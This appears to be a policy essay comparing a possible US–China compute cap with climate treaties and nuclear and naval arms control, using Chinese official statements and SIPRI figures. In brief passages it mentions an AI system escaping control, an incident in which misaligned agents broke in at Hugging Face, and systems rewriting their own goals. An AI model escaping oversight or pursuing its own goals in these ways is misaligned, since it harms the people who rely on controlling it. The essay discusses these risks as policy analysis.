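At least for now, far fewer actors can cause an AI catastrophe than can contribute to climate change. Nearly every country emits greenhouse gases, but training the most capable AI takes a large share of the chip supply, which is very concentrated. The United States and China together have about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, so an agreement between them could cover most dangerous training runs.

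That advantage would shrink over time. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a training run that takes 10,000 H100s about three weeks today would take the same chips around nine hours four years from now. Biological and cyber misuse already involve more actors, because an attacker needs only access to a capable model. Two governments could delay these dangers by agreeing on a cap, but they would eventually need other countries to join.

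AI could also cause harm much faster than climate change. Carbon dioxide builds up over decades, whereas a cyberattack can spread within hours, and an AI system that escaped control might leave no chance to respond. This speed makes an agreement harder to enforce, but it could make leaders more willing to sign one, because they might suffer the disaster themselves instead of leaving it to their successors.

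Climate science is also far more certain than the science of AI risk. Scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air and estimate how much warming another tonne will cause, but AI researchers have no comparable estimate of how much danger another 10^24 FLOP will add. The ceilings in the published treaty drafts differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because nobody knows how much compute it takes to make a dangerous system.

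*Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013), by the economist Scott Barrett, examines how this kind of uncertainty affects cooperation when a catastrophe begins once total emissions cross a threshold. If countries know where the threshold is and the disaster would be bad enough, none of them wants to cross it, so they mainly have to coordinate, which a treaty can help them do. If the threshold could be anywhere within a wide range, a country that emits a little more saves money for certain and adds only slightly to the risk, so each is tempted to keep emitting.

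Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this theory in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). In groups of ten, each person could give money to prevent a loss that would hit the whole group. Groups that knew the required total usually raised enough, but cooperation collapsed when the total was uncertain. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

This suggests that Washington and Beijing need a better idea of which AI systems are dangerous, but don't have to settle whether superintelligence would kill everyone or merely do enormous damage. In further research, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation often recovered once the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face could help narrow that range for AI, if developers share what they learn. The experiments involved small payments by volunteers, though,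 and two governments that can inspect each other might cooperate under more uncertainty than the volunteers did.

One country's restraint also protects the world less reliably in AI than in climate policy. Closing a coal plant in China cuts global emissions even if the United States keeps burning coal, although some industry may move abroad. But if China stops building dangerous AI and the United States continues, an American system could still cause the whole disaster.

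China's restraint would remove a smaller share of the danger if each country's system were riskier. If each system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one country stops. If each has a 90% chance, the combined risk falls from 99% to 90%. In that case, the country that stopped would have given up its position in the AI race and would still be in almost as much danger.

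Barrett's theory leads to a similar conclusion for a threshold that one country can cross alone. If the United States is certain to cross it, China is no safer for staying below. A shared danger can therefore give both countries a strong reason to stop together without giving either a good reason to stop first.

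## What reasons does China give, and to which audience?

In July 2026 the Chinese government hosted leaders from several Asian countries in Shanghai and talked mostly about sharing AI with poorer nations. When American AI executives called for a slowdown that September, Chinese state media rejected the idea as a scheme to hold China back. Chinese speakers appealed to "development" both times, but not always to make the same claim. A demand for fairness to late developers would support the equity reading, while a demand to be free of American restrictions fits the relative-power reading better.

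### Equal rights and help for poorer countries

China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping presented in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for financing infrastructure abroad. The initiative's central claim is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It calls for aid to developing countries and a larger say for them in setting the rules. It also objects to technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt AI supply chains. This objection was fairly obviously aimed at the United States, which had tightened its chip controls the day before Xi spoke.

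China took the less contentious half of this programme to the United Nations. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese resolution on AI "capacity-building", or helping countries acquire the skills, data and computers they need to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The United States also supported it, which required little of Washington because the resolution is not binding and did not change American export controls.

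In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own plan, *Winning the Race*. The Chinese plan describes AI as an "international public good". The phrase expresses a wish that governments would share AI as if it were a public good, although chips do not meet the economist's definition because suppliers can withhold them. Under the plan, countries would help the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) build data centres and networks. Li also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and complained in his speech about the short supply of chips.

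China repeated these themes in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its ambassador there, Jia Guide, called China "an advocate, promoter, and pioneer in AI capacity building", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). Jia also said that countries have a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reported that the day before, Jia's deputy Shen Jian had welcomed a new UN-backed network of training centres and asked for more help with developing countries' needs. One of the network's founding members is at Fudan University in Shanghai, so China is among those providing the training.

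Eleven days after Jia spoke, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked, "How to realize AI for all when the divide keeps widening?" He then announced the creation of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year before, as reported in People's Daily's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026).

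The Chair's Statement, which the hosts issued the same day, gives the fullest account of China's position. Its Chinese text names the presidents and prime ministers in the audience, who came from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. Its fifteen points cover subjects from jobs to cultural diversity, and four deal mainly with safety. The hosts wanted to correct the "uneven distribution of resources" and "unjust distribution of power" in AI, and to guarantee all states equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules. WAICO, based in Shanghai, is supposed to help the Global South develop AI faster and catch up with the technological revolution.

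| Text | Claim about equal rights | Anything like CBDR? | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Every country may develop and use AI | Aid for developing countries | Claims a right and backs aid |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Developing countries should have equal chances to benefit | Help from countries able to give it | Sponsor |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Each country should develop AI in its own way | Help with infrastructure | Mostly provider |
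| Jia in Geneva, 2026 | Every country may choose its AI products | Help with capacity | Provider |
| Chair's Statement, 2026 | Equal rights, opportunities and rules | Aid, and extra caution from leading companies | Provider and host |

Neither the 2023 initiative nor the Chair's Statement uses the phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR). China still uses it in climate diplomacy, and Han Zheng invoked it at the Antalya climate summit four months after the Shanghai meeting. The omission may simply be because CBDR is a rule for dividing duties, while these AI texts are mainly about sharing benefits. But the principle would also be awkward for China here, because the size of its AI industry could put it among the countries with the heavier duties.

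"Equal rules" is almost the reverse of CBDR. China benefited from unequal rules at Kyoto, but in AI the most important unequal rules are American export controls, and asking for equal rules is a natural way to object to them. China's fairness argument in AI therefore draws more on the old diplomatic principle that sovereign states are equals than on the climate principle that late developers deserve special treatment.

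The closest thing to CBDR in the Chair's Statement is a request that the world's leading AI companies be cautious in their research and put guardrails on their models. Like CBDR, this would give those with greater capabilities a greater duty, but it leaves out CBDR's other element, responsibility for past harm. The duty also falls on companies instead of states, and would presumably cover DeepSeek as well as OpenAI.

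One of the fifteen points deals directly with compute, and it recommends building large computing clusters where renewable energy is plentiful. The hosts evidently expected the world's compute to grow. Chip restrictions were a pressing matter for many of the Chinese companies at the conference, but they appear only indirectly, in another point that calls for fair competition among companies from every country and for stable supply chains. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is designing its hardware and open models around compute constraints.

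In climate talks China asks richer countries to lead and to pay. In most of the AI texts it offers help instead, although when it objects to monopolies it is still asking for its own access to technology. A country can honestly do both, receiving help from countries ahead of it and giving help to those behind. Giving help also brings China customers for its models and influence over technical standards. When Jia defends a country's right to choose its AI products, this serves that country but may also help Chinese companies sell to it.

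### What Amodei asked for

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, provoked the Chinese replies in September. Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so, but he didn't propose a halt.

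The plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while finding ways to verify that everyone complied. China would become involved at the third step, though Amodei added that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

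Amodei asked Washington for something more definite. He said the United States should "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", and should crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The American rule of 19 November on rented chips has since put part of this into effect. Amodei expected such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). He said slowing down was meant to allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

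China would therefore have been joining a slowdown that left it further behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), said the obvious question from Beijing's side is what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants it while cutting off China's access to advanced compute.

Amodei's combination has a bargaining logic. In the earlier bargaining example, the further behind China expects to be without a deal, the wider the compute gap it will accept. Tighter export controls could therefore make China more willing to sign an unfavourable deal, but only if it believes the controls will hold it back. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, reports the Chinese technology analyst Ma Jihua's view that China's progress "will not be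 constrained by the US". China would have reason to say this whether it was confident or was worried and wanted better terms.

### The replies from Beijing

The foreign ministry's answer was the mildest. Asked on 14 September about the essay, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News. Guo also called for open and inclusive AI development for the benefit of all, without mentioning chips or developing countries. The ministry criticised the tone of the proposal and didn't address whether AI companies should slow down. Xi and Trump were due to discuss AI ten days later, which gave the ministry a good reason to keep its answer vague.

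The commerce ministry was harsher, but it was responding to a warning from American security agencies that Chinese developers were copying American models through distillation. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay appeared, a spokesperson accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. The ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese firms for it. Stan presents very similar words as the ministry's response to the essay, but the dates make that unlikely.

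Even this statement appeals to fairness. The spokesperson said that Washington wanted to keep other countries from sharing in the achievements of AI, and offered talks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. But the complaint was mainly about sanctions that Chinese companies might face.

*Global Times*, a state-run newspaper known for its nationalism, attacked the essay in an editorial on 13 September, calling it "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI, ABC News reported. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator whom the paper interviewed, made a more precise objection: Amodei admits that pacing AI requires China's cooperation, yet wants to widen the American lead over China. That describes the essay fairly, though Amodei could argue that only a country with a secure lead can risk slowing down.

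Other commentators questioned Anthropic's motive. According to Sputnik, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that Anthropic faces growing competition from cheap Chinese open models and wants to protect itself. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted in the same article, was also suspicious and thought Amodei was arguing for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic.

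A few days later, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) went further. It quotes several experts who thought that American executives calling for a slowdown and American politicians refusing one had the same purpose, which was to contain China. It is hard to imagine an American proposal that someone with this view would accept as sincere. Ma did at least make a testable prediction, that no company would really slow down. Anthropic has since held back its own work, though for a short time, by postponing the training of its next large model by at least six weeks.

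Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages" or to constrain other countries' development. This is close to the complaint that late developers make in climate talks. It would be a good argument against a freeze, and Brazil's government could make it as easily as China's. The article also repeats Jia's July remarks from Geneva about helping other countries, which were written for a United Nations audience but evidently seemed useful to Chinese journalists against Washington too.

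Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairs, gave a reply from industry. He said that Chinese AI developers could not yet perceive the risks their American counterparts reported and should build faster, according to Stan (2026), in *‘Speed up their pace’*. Huawei has a commercial interest in this because it sells the chips those developers would use. But the argument doesn't depend on hostility to the United States, since a company that hasn't reached a danger may see no reason to slow down for it.

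### "Development is paramount"

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and a separate essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman again called for caution. A panel of senior Chinese AI experts responded on 2 December at an AI governance forum in Hong Kong, according to a *South China Morning Post* report cited in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

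"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gao argued that regulators should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another", but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller version of Gao's remarks.

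Xue Lan, who moderated the panel, was more cautious, warning that the companies building the leading models might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set for it. Xue heads Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance and is an important outside adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

That is a serious problem for Gao's proposal, because a regulator can't restrict just the dangerous systems unless someone can identify them beforehand. If even the developers can't, the regulator must either wait for an accident or limit something it can measure, such as compute. Xue is not known to have drawn that conclusion. But the disagreement was about how to recognise dangerous AI, and had little to do with the needs of poor countries or American hegemony.

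Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to letting powerful people with vested interests set the pace of AI. Gong argued that evidence and markets should set it, under strict safety rules like those in civil aviation, and that companies should have to report incidents. The aviation comparison supports a little more restraint than Gong may have intended, because a regulator can keep a new airliner from flying until its maker shows it is safe.

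The panel also saw room for cooperation with Washington. After their September summit, the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala notes that the status of both is unclear. Gong wanted the two sides to first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. A notification system would reveal something about each country's AI without changing the balance of chips between them, so it should be easier to accept than a cap on compute.

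### Official words, press comment and translation

These texts differ in authority. A foreign ministry spokesperson gives the government's position. A *Global Times* editorial gives the view of a state-run newspaper, a view the government tolerates or encourages but may not adopt. An academic interviewed there has less authority than the editorial. Gao and Xue advise the state but don't speak for it. Reporters can blur these differences. Faisal, for instance, writes that the foreign ministry dismissed the slowdown as a way to preserve American supremacy, but that charge came from the newspaper and its experts.

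Editors also choose what each audience reads. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Hong Kong forum describes a gathering about trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI, and quotes the chairman of the host university's council saying that the question had moved from what AI can do to what it should do. It leaves out the panel's remarks about slowing down, so its readers would get a quite different idea of the day from readers of the *South China Morning Post*.

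Translation causes smaller problems that sometimes matter. In Xinhua's English version, the commerce ministry complained of a "computing power monopoly". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in *Global Times*, has "a monopoly over computing power", which means almost the same. Both versions refer to what a compute cap would limit. ABC News has "monopoly of the AI industry", which would be a complaint about market share. The editorial's "playbook" appears as "script" in Stan, which changes the meaning less.

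The Chinese word for development, *fazhan*, is harder to interpret. In the Chair's Statement it appears in the terms for developing countries and the UN's sustainable development goals, in the phrase for building AI, and in a standard Communist Party formula about balancing development with security. English is similarly ambiguous, since a "right to develop AI" could mean a right to build the technology or a poor country's right to grow richer with its help. A diplomat may be happy to leave both meanings open.

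China also addresses a domestic audience. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but the *Qiushi* article didn't call for slowing down. The journal's main readers are officials and Party members, so the concern is not just for show abroad.

### Three claims inside one word

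When Chinese speakers defend "development" against limits on AI, they may be making any of three claims. The first is that countries that started late deserve help or extra room, as a matter of fairness between rich and poor states. The second is that China should keep building AI because it makes the country richer and more capable. The third is that the United States has no right to contain China.

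Different American concessions would address different Chinese reasons. If Washington paid for data centres in Kenya and Bolivia but kept its chip controls on China, it would partly meet the claim about fairness between rich and poor countries, but not the complaint about containment. If it instead lifted the controls and gave poor countries nothing, it would remove most of the basis for the complaint about containment but leave the gap between rich and poor unchanged. If it paid for the data centres and lifted the controls, but then asked every country to stop training larger models, someone who cared mainly about national growth would still object.

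The table sorts the main statements this way. The last column is an interpretation, and some entries could reasonably go elsewhere.

| Words | Speaker and audience | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| "equal rights to develop and use AI" | Chinese government, to all states | Fairness and freedom from containment |
| Help the Global South catch up | Shanghai hosts, to developing countries | Fairness |
| Choose AI products without taking sides | Jia Guide, to the UN | Freedom from containment, for third countries |
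| "computing power monopoly" | Commerce ministry, to Washington | Freedom from containment |
| "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" | Foreign ministry, to the press | None clearly; nearest to containment |
| "Cold War playbook" | *Global Times* editorial | Freedom from containment |
| "lock in existing technological advantages" | Xin Qiang, in *Global Times* | Fairness and freedom from containment |
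| Build faster | Eric Xu, to the AI industry | National growth |
| "Development is paramount" | Gao Wen, to an international forum | National growth |

China mostly appeals to fairness for poor countries when it addresses the UN and the Global South, and mostly objects to containment when it replies to Washington. When fairness is its main claim, China usually makes it on behalf of other countries, but the equity reading requires China to make it for itself. The 2023 initiative and Xin's comment come closest to such a claim, though both can be read equally well as complaints about American restrictions.

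The national-growth statements are also ambiguous. Average income in China is still far below the American level, so Gao's use of "paramount" could reflect a developing country's priorities, but a technologist in any country might say the same in response to a proposal to slow the field down. In the reported remarks, Gao doesn't compare China with richer countries or ask for special treatment.

Complaints about containment fit the relative-power reading more easily, but not entirely. Fearon's test for relative gains was whether a government fears what its rival could do to it with an advantage. The commerce ministry's statement partly meets this test, since the ministry accused Washington of using its hold on computing power to suppress Chinese companies. Lee, in ABC News, describes the fear as mutual, with each country trying to make sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint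 over them". Wanting to escape such pressure is a security motive even if China does not aim to overtake the United States. The complaints are also partly about fairness, because the controls treat Chinese buyers differently from others.

China's appeals to fairness vary with the audience, but that doesn't show whether they are sincere. A government that truly cared about poor countries would discuss their needs with them, and would complain about chip controls to Washington, which imposes them. A government that cared only about power would say much the same things to win allies among poor countries and concessions from Washington.

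Statements that put China at a disadvantage would be better evidence. China could tell developing countries that, as the second-largest AI power, it should accept heavier duties than they do, which would apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) against its own interest. Or it could tell Washington how much room to grow it would need before accepting a limit, which would weaken its bargaining position somewhat. China's foreign and commerce ministries did neither in September.

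## What do weaker military rivals, China among them, ask for in arms control?

China has been more specific about nuclear weapons than about AI. For years it has told the United States and Russia that it will discuss limits only after they make deep cuts, and in November 2026 President Trump mentioned a figure. If the relative-power reading is right, a compute cap resembles an arms control treaty more than a climate treaty, and China's requests as the weaker nuclear power suggest what it might want over chips.

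### Three unequal arsenals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes the most widely used estimates of nuclear forces. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400. The News reports that SIPRI's estimates for the two largest stockpiles range from 3,700 to 4,400, so the American figure must be about 3,700. Some reports, such as TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, give Russia and the United States more than 5,000 each because they also count retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

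The United States has about six usable warheads for every Chinese one, and Russia has about seven. China is adding warheads faster than any other country and could pass 1,000 by 2030, but that would still be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. The American lead in compute is similar, at about seven to one, but it is probably growing.

### "Special and primary" responsibility

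China set out its position most fully in a November 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. In it, China argues that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament and should make "drastic and substantive reductions". It says all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe", but doesn't specify how large those reductions must be before that happens.

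In July 2020, the first Trump administration wanted China to join talks with Russia on replacing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Fu Cong, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, called the proposed three-way talks a "hoax". He said China would gladly join "the next day" if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, according to CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* (2020). China then had about 320 warheads, so the United States would have had to give up more than 4,500, counting retired ones. Fu added that he knew this wouldn't happen, which meant China risked little by making the offer. China has since nearly doubled its arsenal.

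New START expired on 5 February 2026. That day the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China would stay out of disarmament talks "for the time-being", because its nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 5, 2026* (2026)). Lin also urged Washington to accept a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits. Keeping those limits would have capped the two larger arsenals and left China free to expand its own, so the offer suited China whether or not it was fair.

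Thomas DiNanno of the US State Department named "the breakout growth of Chinese nuclear weapons stockpiles" as one of two priorities for future arms control, the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports. China's disarmament ambassador again refused to take part. In October, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called it unfair and unreasonable to ask China to join at this stage, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com.

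This argument has the same form as CBDR in climate treaties. Every nuclear-weapon state should eventually disarm, but those with more weapons must act first. Climate treaties base each country's duties on its wealth and past emissions, whereas China's nuclear principle bases them only on the size of its arsenal. Russia would have the same duty to cut first as the United States, although it is much poorer. Britain grew rich early by burning coal, but it would not have to cut first because it has set its ceiling at 260 warheads. China's own duty would stay the same if its people became as rich as Americans, but would grow if it built 4,000 warheads, even if its people stayed poor.

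A military rival with no concern for poverty would also demand that the stronger side move first, so that demand is weak evidence for the equity reading. When the hosts in Shanghai asked the leading AI companies to be especially cautious, they could have been drawing on either climate diplomacy or nuclear diplomacy.

China also applies the principle selectively. The white paper places the duty on "countries", in the plural, but ambassador Li Chijiang placed it on "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" when he spoke at the United Nations in October 2026 (Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026)). Li clearly meant the United States, because he went on to quote its ambition for the world's "most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent". But SIPRI estimates that Russia has the largest usable stockpile. A consistent rule of fairness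 would have included Russia, and China's rivalry with the United States is the more likely reason for leaving it out.

### What China fears from a larger arsenal

China also makes a security argument in the white paper. It describes its nuclear weapons as a response to "nuclear threats and blackmail" and a way to "break the existing nuclear monopoly", language close to the commerce ministry's complaint in September 2026 about a "computing power monopoly". China also objects to Golden Dome, the missile defence system the United States is developing, and to American missiles stationed in Asia.

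Missile defences worry a country with a small arsenal more than one with a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that an American first strike destroyed 90% of China's warheads and American defences stopped 90% of those China fired back. If China had 620 warheads, 62 would survive the strike and about six would reach their targets. If it had 3,700, 37 would reach their targets. Chinese planners who feared such an attack would therefore want more warheads, even if they did not want to match the United States.

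Fearon's test for relative gains requires this kind of fear, but the fear doesn't fully explain China's current build-up. China says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", but that minimum can rise whenever American forces improve. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds that China's white paper gives only a limited view of the reasons for the build-up.

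China also appeals to development in nuclear diplomacy, mostly when discussing reactors. In the same October speech, Li said that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should not weaken developing countries' right to peaceful nuclear energy. The white paper extends this argument to technology in general and objects to the abuse of export controls. China can keep its fairness claim about power stations separate from its security claim about warheads, but AI chips have both civilian and military uses, so both claims concern the same chips.

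The white paper's short section on military AI does not include the "special and primary" principle. In it, China asks for prudence and responsibility from "all countries, especially major countries", which would include China. China may have seen no need for a rule about who cuts first when nobody was yet proposing cuts. But it has not so far claimed that the country with the most chips must give some up before others accept a limit.

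### A possible price for stopping

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the three countries' leaders. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but agreed to no limits (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will cut 2,000 American weapons in return. He called that "a hard thing" to do (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

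The table compares that exchange with other possible outcomes, using SIPRI's estimates of usable warheads. Russia is left out for simplicity.

| Outcome | American warheads | Chinese warheads | American warheads per Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze now | 3,700 | 620 | 6.0 |
| No deal, and only China builds, to 1,000 | 3,700 | 1,000 | 3.7 |
| The exchange Trump described | 1,700 | 620 | 2.7 |
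| Fu's condition from 2020, at China's present level | 620 | 620 | 1.0 |

A freeze would leave China worse off than continuing to build. The exchange Trump described would leave it better off than reaching 1,000 warheads, because China would need about 1,350 to achieve the same ratio by building alone. But the exchange falls well short of the parity Fu asked for. If Trump's account is accurate, China would accept a lasting American lead as long as it was much smaller than today's, as one would expect from a government trying to improve its position rather than establish a principle of equality.

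The figure comes only from Trump, however, and Xi didn't repeat it in his published remarks. The 2,000 weapons might also include retired warheads, of which the United States has more than 1,000, and the offer would then be a much smaller concession by Washington.

Xi's published statement that day called for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but omitted the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) also quotes him as saying that major countries "shoulder special responsibilities", and he counted China among them. Xi was talking about peace in general, so this may have been a host's courtesy and not a change of policy. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that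 no negotiations were under way.

In that article, the association's director, Daryl Kimball, proposes that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze their forces as a first step. They would also promise not to load more warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers. This promise would benefit China, because the United States has spare warheads in storage and could deploy them faster than China could build new ones. But China would still have to stop expanding its forces while far behind.

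China also has concerns besides the size of the gap. The United States and China last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan, a dispute that a cut in the American arsenal would not have settled.

### Japan and the 5:5:3 ratio

Japan, a weaker naval power than the United States or the British Empire, accepted a lower limit in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each.

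Japan had asked for a fleet with 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The difference mattered because Japanese planners believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. With Japan at 70%, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's, slightly too small to attack, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as large, which was enough.

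Japan accepted 60% partly because it expected to do worse in a naval race. Its navy was already consuming nearly a third of the government's budget, and the United States was carrying out a huge shipbuilding programme. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, judged that Japan couldn't keep up with American industry. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, an American fleet would be weaker in Japanese waters than its tonnage suggested, which made up for some of the gap between 60% and the 70% Japan had wanted.

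The earlier bargaining example fits Japan's case well. A 5:3 ratio makes g, the leader's share minus the follower's, equal to 0.25. Japan expected a larger gap without a treaty, so an unequal cap improved its position.

By 1934 Japan's leaders had different expectations. The army had seized Manchuria, Japan had announced it was leaving the League of Nations, and officers who had always opposed the ratio now dominated the navy. They planned battleships far larger than the treaty allowed, which they hoped would offset American numbers. The treaty was also becoming less useful to Japan because the United States, which had long built fewer ships than it was entitled to, was preparing to build more. In March 1934 Congress authorised construction up to the treaty limits.

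At talks in London in autumn 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit on its fleet as the United States and Britain. Many Japanese resented their lower ratio as a mark of inferior status, and their diplomats argued that every country had an equal right to security. Japan also had a military motive, because equal fleets would have given it control of the western Pacific while the Americans and the British had other oceans to defend. When the other two refused, Japan gave notice on 29 December that it would leave the naval treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later.

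*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, cites this history as a warning against any binding AI agreement. It argues that the treaty shifted the naval competition in favour of whichever country was willing to leave. This is partly true, since the United States had left Guam and the Philippines poorly defended and Japan captured both within six months of attacking Pearl Harbor. But leaving the treaty didn't enable Japan to outbuild the United States. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States completed ten new battleships and Japan completed two. Although the war affected what both countries built, the 5:1 ratio is evidence that Katō had been right about American industry.

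A compute freeze would be much harsher on China than the naval treaty was on Japan. The treaty allowed Japan 60% of the American tonnage, while a freeze at seven to one would allow China about 14% of American compute. If the United States stayed at the 14 million H100-equivalents assumed earlier, China would need 8.4 million to match Japan's ratio, more than four times its present stock.

Japan's choices suggest that how a weaker power expects the ratio to change can matter more than the current ratio. In chips, China's position is somewhat like Japan's in 1922, because production figures point to a widening gap. In warheads, China is catching up and expects to do better without a limit, as Japan expected to in 1934. A Chinese government that cared only about relative power should therefore be more willing to freeze chips for a few years than warheads, even though the American lead is about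 the same size in both.

### Where chips differ from warheads and battleships

Battleships and warheads have no large civilian use, so Japan gave up no trade or industry when it scrapped ships in 1922, and it saved a great deal of money. If China limited its chips, it would give up economic growth as well as military strength, and its government could reasonably object even if it had no rival. Fairness would therefore probably matter more in talks about compute than it has in arms control.

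Ships and warheads are also easier to count than AI compute. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch. Estimates of nuclear forces are less certain, but the commander of American strategic forces put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, within 5% of SIPRI's figure. Estimates of the compute inside China vary far more, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

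R Street goes further and argues that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. That claim is too strong for chips and training runs, which inspectors could measure in FLOP, but fair for capability. A ton of battleship had about the same military value in 1930 as in 1922, whereas better algorithms let the same chips do more each year.

Nuclear limits can be hard to verify too. The United States accuses China of a secret test explosion in June 2020, equivalent to only about ten tons of explosive, and the two countries were still arguing about it six years later. CNN reported in October 2026 that China had proposed mutual visits to nuclear laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to the Arms Control Association, according to its *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). China argues in the white paper that each country should decide for itself how much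 to reveal about its nuclear forces. Secrecy matters more to the side with fewer weapons, because an enemy that can find them all may be able to destroy them all.

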